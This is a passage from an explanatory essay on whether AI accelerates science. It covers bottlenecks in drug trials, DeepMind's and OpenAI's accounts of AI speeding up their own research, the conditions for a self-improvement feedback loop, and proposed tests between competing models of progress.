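Biologists, by contrast, have to make a protein and test it in a living system to find out whether it does what a model predicts. Codreanu told Gamble that checking AI output is a "verification tax", and in the physical sciences that checking means running the experiment. James Zou, who builds automated laboratories at Stanford University, told Hall that machines can so far run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories are also expensive.

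Trials in people are slower still. If a drug is meant to prevent heart attacks over five years, researchers have to follow patients for about five years, unless they can find an earlier sign that it works. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. If discovery took no time, the whole process would take seven years instead of ten, which is only about 1.4 times as fast.

AI could help much more by choosing better drugs to test. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better predictions cut that to eight in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many successful drugs. No single trial would be shorter, so someone who looked only at the bottleneck formula would overlook this gain. It depends on whether machines can use existing data to predict what happens in a human body.

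### Has AI sped up AI research?

AI companies should be among the first to benefit, since they have the best models and do most of their research on computers. Yet in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, except that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

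Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported the interview on November 29.

The two statements could both be true. Steady progress tends to take more and more research effort, and AI may have supplied the extra effort. In that case, the gains depended on AI but came no faster than before. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. The report is the stronger evidence on speed because it includes measurements, though it can't show how fast DeepMind would have progressed without AI.

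OpenAI's account of its own research, *Research acceleration* (2026), is more positive. It reports that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments by September. The company also judged that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it expected overall progress to speed up less than these measures suggest, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. Computing power is one, since a researcher who thinks of ten times as many experiments still has to run them on the same chips.

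Whether progress in AI could feed on itself depends on how much each gain helps with the next. If machine researchers double the performance of their successors, but those successors improve the next generation by only 1.5 times, and so on, the gains shrink and progress levels off. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance, many times in a row. Forethought cites estimates from several areas of software that meet this condition, and puts the chance of such a feedback loop at roughly even. DeepMind's steady index shows no sign of a loop up to October, but people were still involved in most of the work, so the index doesn't rule out a loop once they no longer are.

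### What the reduction thesis predicts

Existing knowledge alone does not determine the rate of discovery. If it did, models should have sped up every field they had read about. Instead, early models discovered very little, and progress then came first in mathematics, where models could reason for a long time and check the result, even though they had also read a vast amount of biology.

The successes in mathematics hardly test the weak form of the thesis, which concerns capability. Mathematicians had long worked on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so proving it adds to knowledge but changes little about what people can build. A better test would compare countries with the same access to new discoveries, to see whether they gain similar abilities within a decade or two or whether those with more factories, hospitals and skilled workers pull ahead.

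Vinding's two models of progress also lead to different predictions. If cognitive ability is the main limit, better thinking should speed up laboratory work too, because scientists would choose better experiments. If it is only one of many limits, work should pile up wherever machines can't yet help. The growing backlogs in Google's survey fit the second model. But scientists have mostly used AI to read, write and analyse data, so a supporter of the first model could reply that machines have hardly begun to choose experiments.

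A trial could help decide between them. Researchers could give capable models to randomly chosen laboratories, keep staff and equipment the same in all the laboratories, and count how many of each one's findings other groups reproduce. If the laboratories with models produced several times as many reproducible findings, poor thinking had been holding experiments back more than the backlogs suggest. If they produced about as many as the others, the limits were laboratory space and time. The answer will take longer in medicine, since a drug that a machine designs in 2026 may not finish its trials until the late 2030s.
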